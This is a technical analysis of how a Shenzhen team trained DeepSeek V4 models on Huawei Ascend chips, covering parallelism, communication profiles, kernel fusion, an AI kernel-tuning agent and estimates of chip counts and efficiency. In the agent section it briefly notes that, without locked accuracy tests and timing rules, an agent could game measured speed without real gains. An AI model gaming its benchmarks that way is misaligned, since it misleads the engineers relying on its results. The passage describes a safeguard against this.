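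6. What does it mean for export controls? McGuire sees V4 as evidence that the American controls are working and should be tighter. AI Proem thinks that the same controls give Chinese labs a stronger reason to build a system of their own. Both wrote before the Shenzhen announcement, and a successful run on Huawei's chips does not by itself decide between them, because the number of chips Huawei can make may matter more than what a thousand of them can do.

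## How the model was spread across the chips

Even a compressed copy of V4-Pro needs at least two Ascend nodes of eight packages each just to answer questions, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, vLLM's guide to running the model on its open-source serving software. Training every weight takes hundreds of dies. Each die holds a small part of the model, and the dies have to exchange results many times in every training step. The Shenzhen team had to divide the model so that the dies spent most of their time calculating rather than waiting for one another.

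### A toy model on eight chips

Engineers can divide a training job across chips in four ways, and most large runs combine several of them. A toy model with two layers, each with an attention part and four experts, can show how the four methods fit together on eight chips.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. Chips 1 to 4 hold the first layer and chips 5 to 8 hold the second. The first group sends its results to the second, and in the backward pass the second group sends gradients back to the first.

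Within the first group, chips 1 and 2 can share the attention part through tensor parallelism, which cuts individual matrices into pieces. Suppose one output number is 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8. Chip 1 adds the first two products to get 17, and chip 2 adds the last two to get 53. The chips must then exchange these results and add them to get 70. A real model does this with millions of numbers in every layer, and the next operation often cannot start until the exchange ends.

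Chips 3 and 4 hold a second copy of the same attention weights and process different text, an arrangement called data parallelism. The copies have to stay identical, so the chips combine their gradients before each update. In expert parallelism, each of the four chips holds one whole expert. If the router picks expert 3 for a token on chip 1, chip 1 sends the token to chip 3 and gets the result back. Engineers call this exchange an all-to-all because any chip may need to send tokens to any other.

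The Shenzhen team's layout for V4-Pro resembles the toy model on a larger scale. It divides the 61 layers among eight pipeline stages, splits each attention part between two dies and keeps every expert whole.

### Where the time went

*SLAI T-Rex* breaks the time for one training step into four parts:

T(step) = T(computation) + T(exposed communication) + T(bubble) + T(idle)

Computation is the model's arithmetic. Communication is exposed when a die has nothing to calculate during an exchange; an exchange that runs alongside computation adds little or no time to the step. The bubble is the time pipeline stages spend waiting at the start of a step, when the later stages have no work yet, and at the end, when the earlier stages have none left. Idle time covers the remaining stalls, for example when dies wait for one that has more work.

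The team recorded what the dies were doing under its initial layout. Communication took 40.76 seconds, or 52.2 per cent of all device time:

| Source of the communication | Seconds | Share of communication | Share of device time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 19.71 | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Pipeline transfers | 14.95 | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Expert routing | 5.91 | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

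These figures imply a total of about 78 seconds. The June press reports gave a final pace of 27 seconds per step, and a system 2.93 times slower would take 79 seconds. The profile therefore probably shows one step of the untuned system, with computation and communication mostly running one after the other.

Tensor and data parallelism share a row because they use the same kinds of exchange, so the profile doesn't show how much time each one took. The pipeline row includes a lot of waiting, because a die counts as communicating once it is ready to receive results from its neighbour, even if nothing has arrived.

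The share for expert routing is surprisingly small. In BF16, the 7,168 numbers that represent a token take up about 14 kilobytes. In every layer, the system sends them to six experts and collects six results, so each token can require up to 170 kilobytes of traffic per layer and 10 megabytes over the whole forward pass. The ratio of computation to expert communication is more than six to one in the Shenzhen profile, whereas DeepSeek reported a ratio of about one to one in 2024 for V3, an earlier mixture-of-experts model that it trained on Nvidia chips.

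The team credits the SuperPOD's fast network, and a rough calculation supports this. Links between SuperPODs run at about an eighth of the speed of those inside one. If all the routing had run at that slower speed, it would have taken 47 seconds instead of 5.9, more than all the other communication combined. An ordinary cluster would do better, since some tokens stay within a node and good software avoids sending the same token to a node twice. But routing would probably still be a much larger problem on 910C chips without the SuperPOD network.

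Routing's share was also small because everything else in the step was slow. If routing still took 5.9 seconds in a 27-second step, it would account for 22 per cent of the time.

### Less splitting for the attention part

Tensor and data parallelism were the largest item, so the team first reduced the tensor exchanges. Each die has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so a simple layout would have had to split each matrix among about four dies to fit the model. The team split the matrices in the attention part between two dies instead.

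Splitting each matrix across two dies instead of four cuts each die's traffic over a whole step to about a third of what it was, if the batch and the total number of dies stay the same. In the usual ring method, each die sends 2(t − 1)/t times the size of the result in every exchange, where t is the number of dies that share a matrix. A group of t dies also has to process t times as much text as a single die working alone would, so each die's traffic over a step is proportional to t − 1. With two dies per group, each die also works on larger pieces of the attention matrices, which suits the matrix cores.

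A simple layout splits the experts the same way it splits attention. In the toy model, chips 1 and 2 would each hold half of expert 1 and half of expert 2, and chips 3 and 4 would share the other two experts in the same way. This would save no memory compared with putting one whole expert on each chip. But every token would have to reach both chips that share its expert, and those chips would have to add up their partial results. Splitting one of V4-Pro's expert matrices four ways would also leave each piece only 768 wide, down from 3,072.

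The team avoided this with Parallel Folding, a method from Nvidia's training library Megatron-LM. It distributes the attention part and the experts differently across the same dies. Each expert stays whole on one die, and a single all-to-all exchange delivers the tokens.

This arrangement uses more memory, because each die now holds a larger share of the attention weights and their intermediate results. The extra weights add little, since the experts make up about 97 per cent of the model, but the intermediate results can be large.

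V4-Flash was easier to place, and the team trained it without tensor parallelism. The supervised fine-tuning recipe has four pipeline stages and spreads the experts over 32 dies. The continued pre-training recipe has no pipeline, but it divides each sequence of 65,536 tokens among 16 dies (context parallelism).

### Shorter waits in the pipeline

A pipeline works on several small portions of the batch, or micro-batches, at the same time. While the second stage processes the first micro-batch, the first stage can start on the next one. Even so, the last of eight stages has to wait for seven others before it gets any work. With p stages and m micro-batches, the share of time that a die spends waiting is

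(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The team's profile suggests that each step had 32 micro-batches. It recorded 224 calls per step to the backward kernel for sparse attention and 96 to the backward kernel for the lightning indexer, which is consistent with a die that processes 32 micro-batches through seven layers, three of them with an indexer. The bubble would then be 7/39, or 18 per cent of the time. This is close to the 19.2 per cent that the profile recorded as pipeline transfers, which suggests that most of that time was spent waiting. The team reaches the same conclusion, and adds that uneven work between the stages contributed.

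Its remedy was virtual pipeline parallelism, which gives each die several short groups of layers instead of one long group. In an ordinary pipeline, the first stage might hold layers 1 to 8. With two groups per die, it would hold layers 1 to 4 and layers 33 to 36. The first micro-batch then passes through only four layers on each die and reaches the last die in half the time. For eight stages and 32 micro-batches, the bubble would shrink from 18 to about 10 per cent. Every micro-batch has to go through all eight stages twice, so the dies make about twice as many transfers, but the SuperPOD's network is fast enough to make this worthwhile.

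Uneven work is harder to remove, because 61 layers do not divide equally among eight stages, and the first stage also has to turn tokens into vectors while the last has to calculate the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* 训练支持, a training guide for the open-source toolkit ms-swift, shows how engineers usually deal with this. It splits the 43 layers of V4-Flash into eight stages of 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5, which leaves the first and last stages some room for their extra work.

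### Why the team passed over DeepSeek's own schedule

DeepSeek developed its own pipeline schedule, DualPipe, for V3, and DualPipeV is a later variant. Both overlap the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so the dies can compute for one while the other's tokens are being sent to the experts. The Shenzhen team decided against DualPipeV for two reasons.

One objection to DualPipeV was memory. Even with virtual stages, the dies already reserved between 51.7 and 54.6 of their 64 gigabytes at the peak. The team argues that DualPipeV makes each die keep two groups of layers, which would roughly double the memory for weights and gradients, and that it also keeps more micro-batches in progress. The point about weights is doubtful, because DualPipeV needs only one copy of the model, while DeepSeek's original DualPipe keeps two. Each die holds an early and a late group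 of layers, but if each group is half as long as before, the two take up no extra room. Virtual stages also put more than one group on each die. With about ten gigabytes free, the extra buffers for overlapping two micro-batches could still have been too much.

The other reason is more convincing. DualPipeV mainly helps by hiding expert routing, which took only 7.6 per cent of device time in the profile. Hiding all of it would have made training about 8 per cent faster at best, whereas virtual stages reduce the much longer waits in the pipeline. This argument is weaker after the tuning, because routing takes up a larger share of a faster step. The team says it will revisit pipeline schedules and use operations research, the field it trained the model in, to search for good layouts automatically.

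### Using the wait before routing

The team found a less resource-intensive way to recover some of the time lost around routing. A die can't send tokens to the experts until the router has finished choosing experts and the dies have then determined how many tokens each expert will receive. On Ascend, this caused a visible gap in which the dies calculated nothing.

The shared expert can run during the wait because its work doesn't depend on the router's choice. The team moved the expert's forward computation to the start of the wait. If all seven experts that a token uses are the same size, about a seventh of the expert arithmetic can run in time that was previously idle.

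The all-to-all exchanges also run in the background. The system starts an exchange, continues with work that doesn't depend on it, and waits only when it needs the results. The backward pass offers similar opportunities to overlap exchanges with other work, but the change to the shared expert that *SLAI T-Rex* describes applies only to the forward pass.

### An optimizer in the host's memory

The optimizer's data accounts for three-quarters of the memory in full-parameter training, but the system needs it only once per step. The team therefore used a swap optimizer, which keeps the data in the host computers' memory between updates.

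In the simple version of this, the die loads the data, updates the weights and writes the data back in sequence, and the matrix cores are idle throughout. The team's version cuts the data into chunks and overlaps the three steps, so that while the die updates one chunk, it loads the next and writes back the previous one. Suppose there are ten chunks and each step takes one unit of time per chunk. In sequence, the job takes 30 units. With the steps overlapping, it takes 12, because the first chunk finishes after three units and another finishes every unit after that.

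The speed of the connection to the host limits the method, because a die that updates a chunk faster than it can load the next one has to wait. Large chunks use up some of the memory that the method is meant to free, while small chunks require more transfers, each of which adds overhead.

The team freed memory to fit larger micro-batches and recompute less of the forward pass. The dies apparently still did a lot of recomputation. In profiles taken both before and after the team combined small operations into larger kernels, the forward operation that prepares the input for mHC ran 896 times per step and the backward one 448 times. Without recomputation, the two counts would be equal.

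### What the 2.93-fold gain measures

The team raised MFU on V4-Pro from 11.67 to 34.22 per cent in three stages. It first improved the parallelism, then applied what it calls "NPU-CPU co-optimization", and finally sped up the kernels. The second stage probably includes the swap optimizer, because that relies on the host's memory. The text of *SLAI T-Rex* gives the MFU only before the first stage and after the last.

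Better communication can explain only part of the rise in MFU. Based on the communication profile, removing all communication and changing nothing else would have cut each step to 47.8 per cent of its original time and raised MFU to about 24 per cent. To reach 34.22 per cent, computation would also have had to run about 1.4 times as fast. Since the team can't have removed all communication, the real speed-up in computation must have been larger. Some of it may have come from the new layout, which gave the matrix cores larger pieces to work on, and the rest from rewriting slow kernels. The estimate leaves out any gaps between operations, but these were probably short, because the recorded operations account for nearly the whole step.

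The team describes its starting point only in general terms, as an "open-source baseline recipe" in the abstract and a "default baseline" in the list of contributions. The most likely candidate is MindSpeed-LLM, Huawei's open-source library for training language models on Ascend chips. The team used a MindSpeed-LLM script for its 800-step run on V4-Flash, but it used another library, TorchTitan-NPU, for continued pre-training.

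The kernels are further circumstantial evidence that the team used MindSpeed-LLM, a library from Ascend, Huawei's developer organisation. The team's system initially ran parts of mHC and an unusual normalization step, one without learned weights, on general-purpose kernels written in the language Triton. MindSpeed-LLM's change log lists Triton options for the same two parts of DeepSeek-V4, and few other libraries would have had both on Ascend chips so soon after the model's release.

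If the baseline was an early version of MindSpeed-LLM, the gain of 2.93 times would be smaller against the current version. According to the same log, the developers later removed most of the Triton versions because faster kernels made for Ascend had become stable. The log also lists support for virtual pipeline stages when loading the model's weights.

The low starting point is also weaker evidence against Huawei's chips than it may seem, because V4 was only weeks old and standard training software did not fit it on other hardware either. When AMD adapted V4-Flash to its MI355X chips, it found that the model's mixed attention types, hyper-connections and 256 experts each broke an assumption in standard Megatron-LM code. Some of the gap between 11.67 and 34.22 per cent is therefore due to the newness of the design. Running the original recipe on the same dies would show how much, but the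 team would first have to publish the recipe's name, version and settings.

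## How the slow operations were rewritten

In the untuned system, each die spent nearly half of a 78-second training step running kernels, and many of those kernels left most of the chip idle. The Shenzhen team used an AI agent to tune the largest kernels and merged long chains of small ones into single kernels.

### Why ported code starts slow

Researchers write models in PyTorch as a series of simple operations, such as converting numbers to another format, squaring them and taking the average. In PyTorch's default "eager" mode, every operation launches at least one kernel. Each kernel reads its input from the chip's main memory and writes its result back, and the next kernel then has to read that result. On Nvidia hardware, a compiler can combine several operations into one kernel, so the numbers stay on the chip between operations. Ascend's compiler does this less reliably, so a program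 that ran fast on Nvidia chips can end up running as many small kernels on Ascend.

*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Shenzhen institute, measured the effect by moving a heavily optimised program that trains a small language model from eight Nvidia H100 chips to eight Ascend 910C NPUs.

| Version | Training time | Relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| H100, with the compiler | 128 s | 1.00 |
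| H100, eager mode | 338 s | 2.64 |
| Ascend 910C, first port | 563 s | 4.40 |

The missing compiler was the larger cause of the slowdown. Without it, the Nvidia system was 2.64 times slower, and the Ascend system took 1.67 times as long as the slowed Nvidia system. The paper puts the peak rate of a 910C package at about 76 per cent of an H100's, which would explain a factor of 1.3. If the eight NPUs were dies rather than packages, the weaker hardware could explain all of the 1.67.

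Writing fast Ascend kernels by hand is slow. As Pan, Gao and colleagues explain in *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper from Huawei, the programmer has to control every transfer between main memory and the small buffers beside the cores. Each operator consists of a program on the host computer that decides how to divide the data and a kernel on the chip that does the calculation. The operator's speed depends on how well the two work together.

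DeepSeek-V4 added several operations that few people had tuned for training. Huawei had working inference software on the day the model was released. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN supported the model that early. But inference does not use the backward pass, which contains the slowest kernel in the Shenzhen profile.

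### One training step, kernel by kernel

*SLAI T-Rex* reports 206,503 kernel launches and 39.84 seconds of computation in a profile of one step. The system launched about 920 kernels for every layer and micro-batch.

| Operation | Launches | Average time | Share of kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward | 224 | 27.6 ms | 16.86% |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 5,600 | 0.84 ms | 12.77% |
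| Matrix multiplication in the experts | 1,344 | 2.59 ms | 9.50% |
| Conversion between number formats | 40,063 | 0.06 ms | 6.02% |
| Lightning indexer, backward | 96 | 21.1 ms | 5.52% |
| Addition | 16,579 | 0.12 ms | 5.40% |
| Everything else | 142,597 | about 0.1 ms | 43.9% |

The matrix cores are busy for about 95 per cent of the time during the expert multiplications. In the backward pass of sparse attention, the vector units calculate for only 9.5 per cent of the time. The kernel spends most of the rest moving data and working out addresses, because each token uses a different set of entries from memory. A chip with a higher peak computing rate but the same memory would run this kernel hardly any faster.

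Fifty-eight per cent of the kernel launches lasted under 20 microseconds. They averaged about 7 microseconds each and together made up only 2.2 per cent of kernel time.

Slightly longer kernels that mostly move data took much more time. Format conversions and additions alone took 11.4 per cent of kernel time. Kernels on the vector cores took 36.5 per cent in total, but the vector units spent only about 15 per cent of that time calculating. They spent 68 per cent loading data and 40 per cent storing it (the three can overlap). Merging these kernels therefore helps mainly by removing memory reads and writes, and secondarily by reducing launches.

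### Choosing the tile size

The team's AI agent, AuraKernel, speeds up kernels that already give correct results, starting with how they divide the data. The buffers beside the cores are far too small for a whole matrix, so a kernel loads one block, or tile, at a time. If the tiles are too small, the kernel has to load the same numbers repeatedly, but if they are too large, the buffers have no room for the next tile while the cores work on the current one.

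In a matrix kernel, a tile passes through several stages that run at the same time, like an assembly line. AuraKernel's solver picks the division p, from all those that fit the hardware, that gives

min over p of max { T_MTE2(p), T_MTE1(p), T_MAC(p), T_FixPipe(p), T_scalar(p) }

MTE2 is the time to load data from main memory, MTE1 the time to move it to the buffers next to the matrix unit, MAC the time to multiply, FixPipe the time to write the results, and scalar the time to calculate addresses. The solver looks for the division of work whose slowest stage takes the least time.

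Suppose one division needs 6, 2, 3, 1 and 1 microseconds per tile for the five stages, and another needs 4, 3, 4, 2 and 1. The second takes a third less time for the same number of tiles, because it finishes a tile every 4 microseconds instead of every 6, even though its stage times add up to 14 microseconds rather than 13. The solver also identifies the slowest stage, so the agent doesn't waste effort speeding up a stage that isn't limiting the pace.

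The team fitted the time for each stage to measurements on the chip. For ordinary matrix multiplication, the solver's choice of tiles alone cut the running time by 6.55 per cent. The model of one shared cache is coarse, so its predictions are less accurate for some matrix shapes, and the agent then tests everything on real hardware.

### How the agent searches

A language model proposes a change to the code. The system compiles the new version and runs it against an accuracy test that the agent cannot edit. If the version passes, the system measures its speed on an Ascend NPU. The new version replaces the current best only if

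T(new) ≤ 0.98 × T(best)

because a gain of less than 2 per cent could be measurement noise. The agent may not move calculations outside the part that the system times, or switch to a different programming language when the task is to improve an existing kernel. Without such rules, an agent could lower the measured time without making the training any faster.

To decide what to try next, AuraKernel uses the method of *K-Search* (2026), which keeps a tree of ideas and can return to an earlier version when a branch fails. Each untested idea gets a score:

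score = c·g + κ·√( ln(1 + N) / (1 + n) ) − γ·d

Here g is the speedup the language model predicts, c is its confidence and d is the difficulty of the change. The middle term favours ideas the agent has rarely tried, where n is the number of visits to this idea and N is the number of visits to all ideas. The constants κ and γ set the weight of exploration and difficulty. If an idea gains more than one and a half times what the model predicted, related ideas move up, and if it gains less than half, they move down. *K-Search* reports an average improvement of 2.1 times over evolutionary search methods on complex kernels.

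After each confirmed gain, AuraKernel stores the edit, the measurements from before it, and how they shifted. When another kernel shows a similar pattern, such as heavy loading with idle vector units, the agent retrieves the matching edits. *AscendOptimizer* (2026), an earlier agent for Ascend, gathers experience by removing optimisations from good kernels and recording which removals slow them down.

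The Shenzhen team found that a fixed library of expert advice can narrow an agent's search too much. Pan and colleagues cite contrary evidence from *AgenticCANN* (2026), in which expert notes on the hardware raised the share of simple element-by-element kernels an agent could produce from 57 to 86 per cent. The two results are compatible, because AgenticCANN writes new kernels and needs basic information, while AuraKernel starts from working code.

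### What AuraKernel achieved

AuraKernel made the backward pass of sparse attention 1.24 times as fast in layers that compress 128 tokens into one entry and 1.21 times as fast in layers that compress four. The original kernel fetched each token's entries separately, although neighbouring tokens use almost the same ones. The team measured an overlap of 0.998, which means that two sets of 1,024 entries differ in about one. The new version handles several neighbouring tokens together, reads all the earlier compressed entries in order, and masks out those that a given token does not use. It also passes some intermediate results in 16 bits instead of 32, subject to checks on the gradients and the loss.

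This method probably suits short texts best. A text of 8,192 tokens, the length the team used for fine-tuning V4-Flash, has at most 2,048 compressed entries. The last token attends to half of them, and tokens in the first half of the text attend to every entry available, so reading all the entries wastes little. A text of a million tokens would have 250,000 entries, and the kernel would read up to 244 times as many as it needs.

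AuraKernel also made 14 smaller operators 2.06 times faster on average. The largest speedup was 11.9 times, for the forward pass of a normalization step that rescales numbers by their typical size. A gain this large was possible only because the original kernel was very inefficient. It processed the attention heads one by one, while the new kernel processes several heads and rows together.

If 2.06 is an ordinary average, most of it comes from two kernels. The backward pass of the same normalization sped up 3.42 times, and without these two, the other 12 kernels would average about 1.13. The team notes that kernels already close to the memory speed limit sped up by only a few per cent.

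*SLAI T-Rex* gives two accounts of the kernel that became 11.9 times faster. In one, AuraKernel tuned a version written in Triton. In the other, it tuned a version that the team had already rewritten in AscendC, Huawei's own kernel language. That rewrite made the kernel 7.48 times faster, but on different input sizes, so multiplying the two figures may not give the overall speedup.

### Merging small kernels: the limited SwiGLU

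For the long chains of small kernels, the team wrote single AscendC kernels that do the work of a whole chain, a technique called kernel fusion. A good example is the activation function inside each expert. An expert first multiplies a token's numbers by two matrices, which gives two lists, a and b. The SwiGLU function combines them element by element. V4's "limited" version first caps both, so that extreme values cannot get through:

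h = a′ · σ(a′) · b′, where a′ = min(a, L) and b′ is b kept between −L and L

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) lies between 0 and 1. If L is 10, a is 2 and b is 12, then a′ stays at 2, b′ becomes 10, σ(2) is about 0.88, and h is about 17.6.

The backward pass takes the gradient g that arrives from the next operation and works out the gradients for a and b:

gradient of a = g · b′ · ( σ + a′·σ·(1 − σ) ) if a ≤ L, otherwise 0

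gradient of b = g · a′ · σ if −L ≤ b ≤ L, otherwise 0

with σ short for σ(a′). In the example the gradient of b is zero, because b is over the cap and a small change to it would not affect h.

This operation takes only a few multiplications per element, but PyTorch's eager mode split its backward pass into 13 kernels per call. The kernels filled arrays with copies of the cap, compared each number with it, combined the true-or-false results, converted formats and joined the two halves of the output. Nearly every kernel read from main memory and wrote back to it.

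The fused kernel reads its inputs once, does the whole calculation in the buffer beside the vector core, and writes each gradient straight to its final place. This cut the backward pass from 0.805 to 0.246 seconds per step, a 3.27-fold speedup. The buffer already holds the values needed for the gradient of the router's weights, so the same kernel calculates that gradient too. This replaced a separate chain of operations that took about 0.08 seconds. In the forward pass, one kernel replaced six and cut the time from 1.480 to 0.167 seconds, an 8.86-fold speedup.

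The team also sped up mHC, DeepSeek's four-copy version of the residual connection. An early line of its Python code converted the 16-bit input to 32 bits, so every later operation had to move twice as many bytes. The new kernels load the 16-bit numbers and convert them only after they reach the chip. They still use 32 bits for sums, where rounding errors would otherwise build up. The time spent on format conversions in this part of the model fell from 413 to 14 milliseconds per step.

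### Why large speedups save little time

The team measured seven fused parts of the model. Two of them handle rotary embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers.

| Part of the model | Kernels before → after | Seconds per step before → after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| mHC before the layer, forward | 14,336 → 8,064 | 1.287 → 0.425 | 3.03 |
| mHC before the layer, backward | 21,504 → 17,920 | 1.913 → 1.019 | 1.88 |
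| mHC after the layer, forward | 7,168 → 3,584 | 1.710 → 0.624 | 2.74 |
| Limited SwiGLU, forward | 5,376 → 896 | 1.480 → 0.167 | 8.86 |
| Limited SwiGLU, backward | 5,824 → 448 | 0.805 → 0.246 | 3.27 |
| Rotary embedding, forward | 14,208 → 2,176 | 1.421 → 0.611 | 2.33 |
| Rotary embedding, backward | 15,744 → 2,176 | 1.599 → 0.451 | 3.54 |
| Sum | 84,160 → 35,264 | 10.2 → 3.5 | 2.9 |

If an operation takes up a fraction f of the step and becomes s times faster, the step takes 1 − f + f/s of its old time. The forward SwiGLU took 1.480 seconds of a step of about 78 seconds, or 1.9 per cent, so making it 8.86 times faster shortens the step by only 1.7 per cent. The backward pass of sparse attention took about 6.2 seconds, or 7.9 per cent of the step, and making it 1.22 times faster saves 1.4 per cent. The normalization kernel with the record speedup was not among the nine largest operations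 in the profile, so it originally took at most about 3 per cent of kernel time.

The small savings from the seven fused parts added up to 6.7 seconds, or 8.6 per cent of the original step. They matter more once communication is faster. At the final pace of 27 seconds per step, going back to the old kernels would make each step about a quarter longer, if none of the extra 6.7 seconds overlapped with communication.

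The fused parts and the faster attention kernels explain only part of the reduction in computation time. Subtracting their savings from the original 39.84 seconds leaves about 32 seconds, which is longer than the entire final step. The rest of the reduction probably came from the new layout, less recomputation and AuraKernel's smaller operators.

### The labour for each new design

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026), another paper from Huawei, argues that engineers writing kernels by hand can no longer keep up, because each new family of models brings new forms of attention and expert routing. V4 is one such family. Matrix multiplication, which takes a third of kernel time, carries over from one model to the next, but sparse attention, the lightning indexer, mHC and the limited SwiGLU all needed special work, often with separate kernels for the forward and backward passes.

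Other chip makers had similar trouble with V4, even for inference. According to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, four main contributors made 31 performance changes to the software for AMD's MI355X in the 26 days after the model's release. Throughput per chip rose 110-fold, but the starting point was barely usable, at about two tokens per second for each user. The AMD chip was still about five times slower than Nvidia's B200 at comparable response speeds, although its memory and peak rates match or exceed the B200's. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to software.

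Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software also failed at first, because its mHC kernel worked only for a model width of 4,096 and V4-Pro's width is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected other widths, and the default settings then produced corrupted output for more than a week, as Shan and colleagues describe. Kernels tuned for one model may need more work even for a larger model of the same family.

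Agents can do part of this work if they can test their code on the chip. Pan and colleagues cite evaluations in which language models wrote a correct AscendC kernel at the first attempt in at most 2.1 per cent of cases, compared with 44 to 53 per cent for CUDA, probably because little AscendC code is public. Their own system, which can compile, test and repair its code, passed all 1,060 standard test cases for 53 operators and 98 per cent of a larger hidden set. Its kernels were on average 1.334 times as fast as the baseline. These results are for the newer Ascend 950PR.

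Fusion is harder to automate. *AgenticCANN* reports that its agent could produce 90 to 100 per cent of element-by-element and normalization kernels on the older 910B, but only 56 per cent of fused ones. In the Shenzhen run, the seven fused parts saved about six times as much time as AuraKernel's work on the backward pass of sparse attention. *SLAI T-Rex* presents this fusion as separate work from AuraKernel and gives a written formula that people can use to review each new kernel, so engineers probably did much of it.

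Chen and colleagues show that in 12 hours the agent TrainBridge cut the average training time of the ported program from 563 to 283 seconds, while a general coding agent cut it only to 419. TrainBridge compares the program before and after Nvidia's compiler has optimised it, infers which wasted work the compiler removed, and looks for the same waste in the Ascend version. In one case it rewrote an operation that shifts part of the attention data by one token, cutting the operation's time from 2.6 to 0.5 milliseconds.

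The method depends on having Nvidia chips and a program that already compiles well on them. Even after tuning, the Ascend version took 2.2 times as long as the Nvidia one. On four other training jobs, the average ratio of Ascend time to Nvidia time fell from 2.8 to 1.5. All of these jobs ran on at most eight devices, so they involved little of the communication between devices that a model like V4-Pro requires.

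Agents save many hours of trying out variants, but people still have to write the accuracy tests, decide how much rounding is acceptable and check that training still works. Pan and colleagues also have a person review each lesson before their system adds it to its shared library. Published kernels, such as those DeepSeek released for Ascend in September 2026, could save other groups more labour than an agent, because everyone who trains the same model can use them.

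## How efficient the run was, and on how many chips

The new layout and faster kernels cut a training step on V4-Pro to 27 seconds. The team has also published an MFU, and press accounts give a rough chip count. All three figures come from the same team, so none of them independently confirms the others. But they depend on one another, so anyone can check whether they are consistent. They agree only loosely, most likely because the published MFU includes some work that the usual definition leaves out.

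### The published figures

The figure of "above 30 per cent" from 5 June is too imprecise to check. 凤凰网 reported an MFU of 34.9 per cent four days later, while *SLAI T-Rex* gives 34.22 per cent. The difference corresponds to about half a second per step, possibly because the team averaged over different stretches of training.

The June step time also fits the July profile of the untuned system, so the press reports and the technical report very probably describe the same system.

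### Chips, cards and dies

The number of chips is much vaguer. Feng and Tom's Hardware reported at least 1,000, and 凤凰网 wrote 千卡级, "thousand-card class", which gives only an order of magnitude. None of the three explains whether a card or chip means a package or a die.

The stability run on V4-Flash used 16 NPUs per node. A SuperPOD node holds eight packages, or 16 dies, which is further evidence that *SLAI T-Rex* counts each die as an NPU.

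The inference results of Zuo and colleagues confirm that by "NPU" they mean the whole package. They report that their system reads 6,688 input tokens per second per NPU, or 4.45 tokens per second for each TFLOPS of peak rate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak rate of 1,503 TFLOPS per NPU, which is twice the package's BF16 rate, as expected for 8-bit arithmetic.

One SuperPOD holds 384 packages. A thousand dies would be 500 packages, or about 1.3 SuperPODs, and a thousand packages would be about 2.6 SuperPODs.

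### Working backwards from the speed

Rearranging the formula for MFU gives the number of dies:

dies = (tokens per step × operations per token) ÷ (seconds per step × MFU × peak rate of one die)

For V4-Pro, *SLAI T-Rex* gives a batch of 1,024 sequences. Its appendix lists sequence lengths only for V4-Flash, 8,192 tokens for supervised fine-tuning and 65,536 for continued pre-training. The shorter length is the better guess for V4-Pro, because the team tested kernels for that model on inputs of 8,192 tokens. A step would then cover 8.39 million tokens. With 294 billion operations per token and the June figures for speed, the sum is

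8.39 million × 294 billion ÷ (27 × 0.349 × 376 trillion) ≈ 696 dies

or about 348 packages. The July MFU gives 710 dies and 355 packages. Both results leave out the arithmetic inside attention, which would raise them by less than a tenth.

The team probably didn't use one full SuperPOD of 384 packages, even though the report's title refers to "Ascend SuperPOD" in the singular. One copy of the attention layers occupies 16 dies, two in each of the eight pipeline stages, and the 1,024 sequences have to divide equally among the copies. The number of copies must therefore be a power of two, and so must the number of dies. A full SuperPOD has 768 dies, enough for 48 copies, and 1,024 isn't divisible by 48.

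The next table shows the MFU that each cluster size would imply at 27 seconds per step, for two possible sequence lengths. It includes the full SuperPOD for comparison.

| Dies | Packages | MFU with 4,096 tokens per sequence | MFU with 8,192 tokens per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 23.7% | 47.4% |
| 768 | 384 | 15.8% | 31.6% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 11.9% | 23.7% |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 5.9% | 11.9% |

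No entry comes very close to the reported MFU of 34.9 per cent. The assumption that the run used a thousand whole packages fits especially badly, because the team would have needed sequences of about 24,000 tokens to reach that MFU on 2,048 dies in 27 seconds.

### A clue in the expert kernels

The kernel profile is another way to estimate the number of chips, without using the reported MFU. The estimate starts from the time a die spent on matrix multiplication in the experts, which averaged 2.59 milliseconds per launch.

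In one layer, a token's six routed experts need about 793 million operations in the forward pass. The system splits these across two launches, an average of 396 million operations per token per launch. A die running at its full 376 TFLOPS could do about 975 billion operations in 2.59 milliseconds, enough for 2,460 tokens. The profile shows the multiplying units active for 86.8 per cent of the time, which lowers this to about 2,130 tokens. The nearest power of two is 2,048, so each die probably contributed 2,048 tokens per micro-batch. A calculation from the kernel that computes the experts' weight gradients gives nearly the same result.

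Two dies could not have shared an 8,192-token sequence in the profiled step, because each would then have contributed 4,096 tokens and the expert kernels would have had to run at about 1.7 times the die's peak rate.

Two combinations remain plausible. The launch counts point to 32 micro-batches per step. If each held one sequence, 1,024 sequences would require 32 copies of the pipeline, and the number of dies depends on how many of them shared the attention part:

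| Dies sharing the attention part | Tokens per sequence | Copies × stages × dies | Total dies | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 32 × 8 × 2 | 512 | 256 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 32 × 8 × 4 | 1,024 | 512 |

The second row is more likely. It matches the 8,192-token kernel tests and, if a card is a die, the "thousand-card class" of the Chinese reports. It also uses a four-way split, which *SLAI T-Rex* gives as its example of a simple layout before tuning. After the team changed to a two-way split, the same 1,024 dies would have held 64 copies, each working on 16 micro-batches.

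So the best estimate is 1,024 dies, or 512 packages. If that is right, the English-language figure of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips is about twice the real number, since a 910C is the whole package. The team would also have used parts of at least two SuperPODs. This need not have slowed the expert routing much, because each group of dies that exchange tokens could stay inside one SuperPOD. Mainly gradients would then cross the slower network between SuperPODs.

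The estimate assumes one sequence per micro-batch and a profile that covers a single die. If the team packed two sequences of half the length into each micro-batch, the count would halve.

### What the MFU probably includes

In each step, both combinations in the table give each die the same amount of work, equivalent to running 8,192 tokens through the whole model. At 27 seconds per step, the usual rule of six operations per active parameter gives an MFU of 23.7 per cent. The reported figure is almost one and a half times that.

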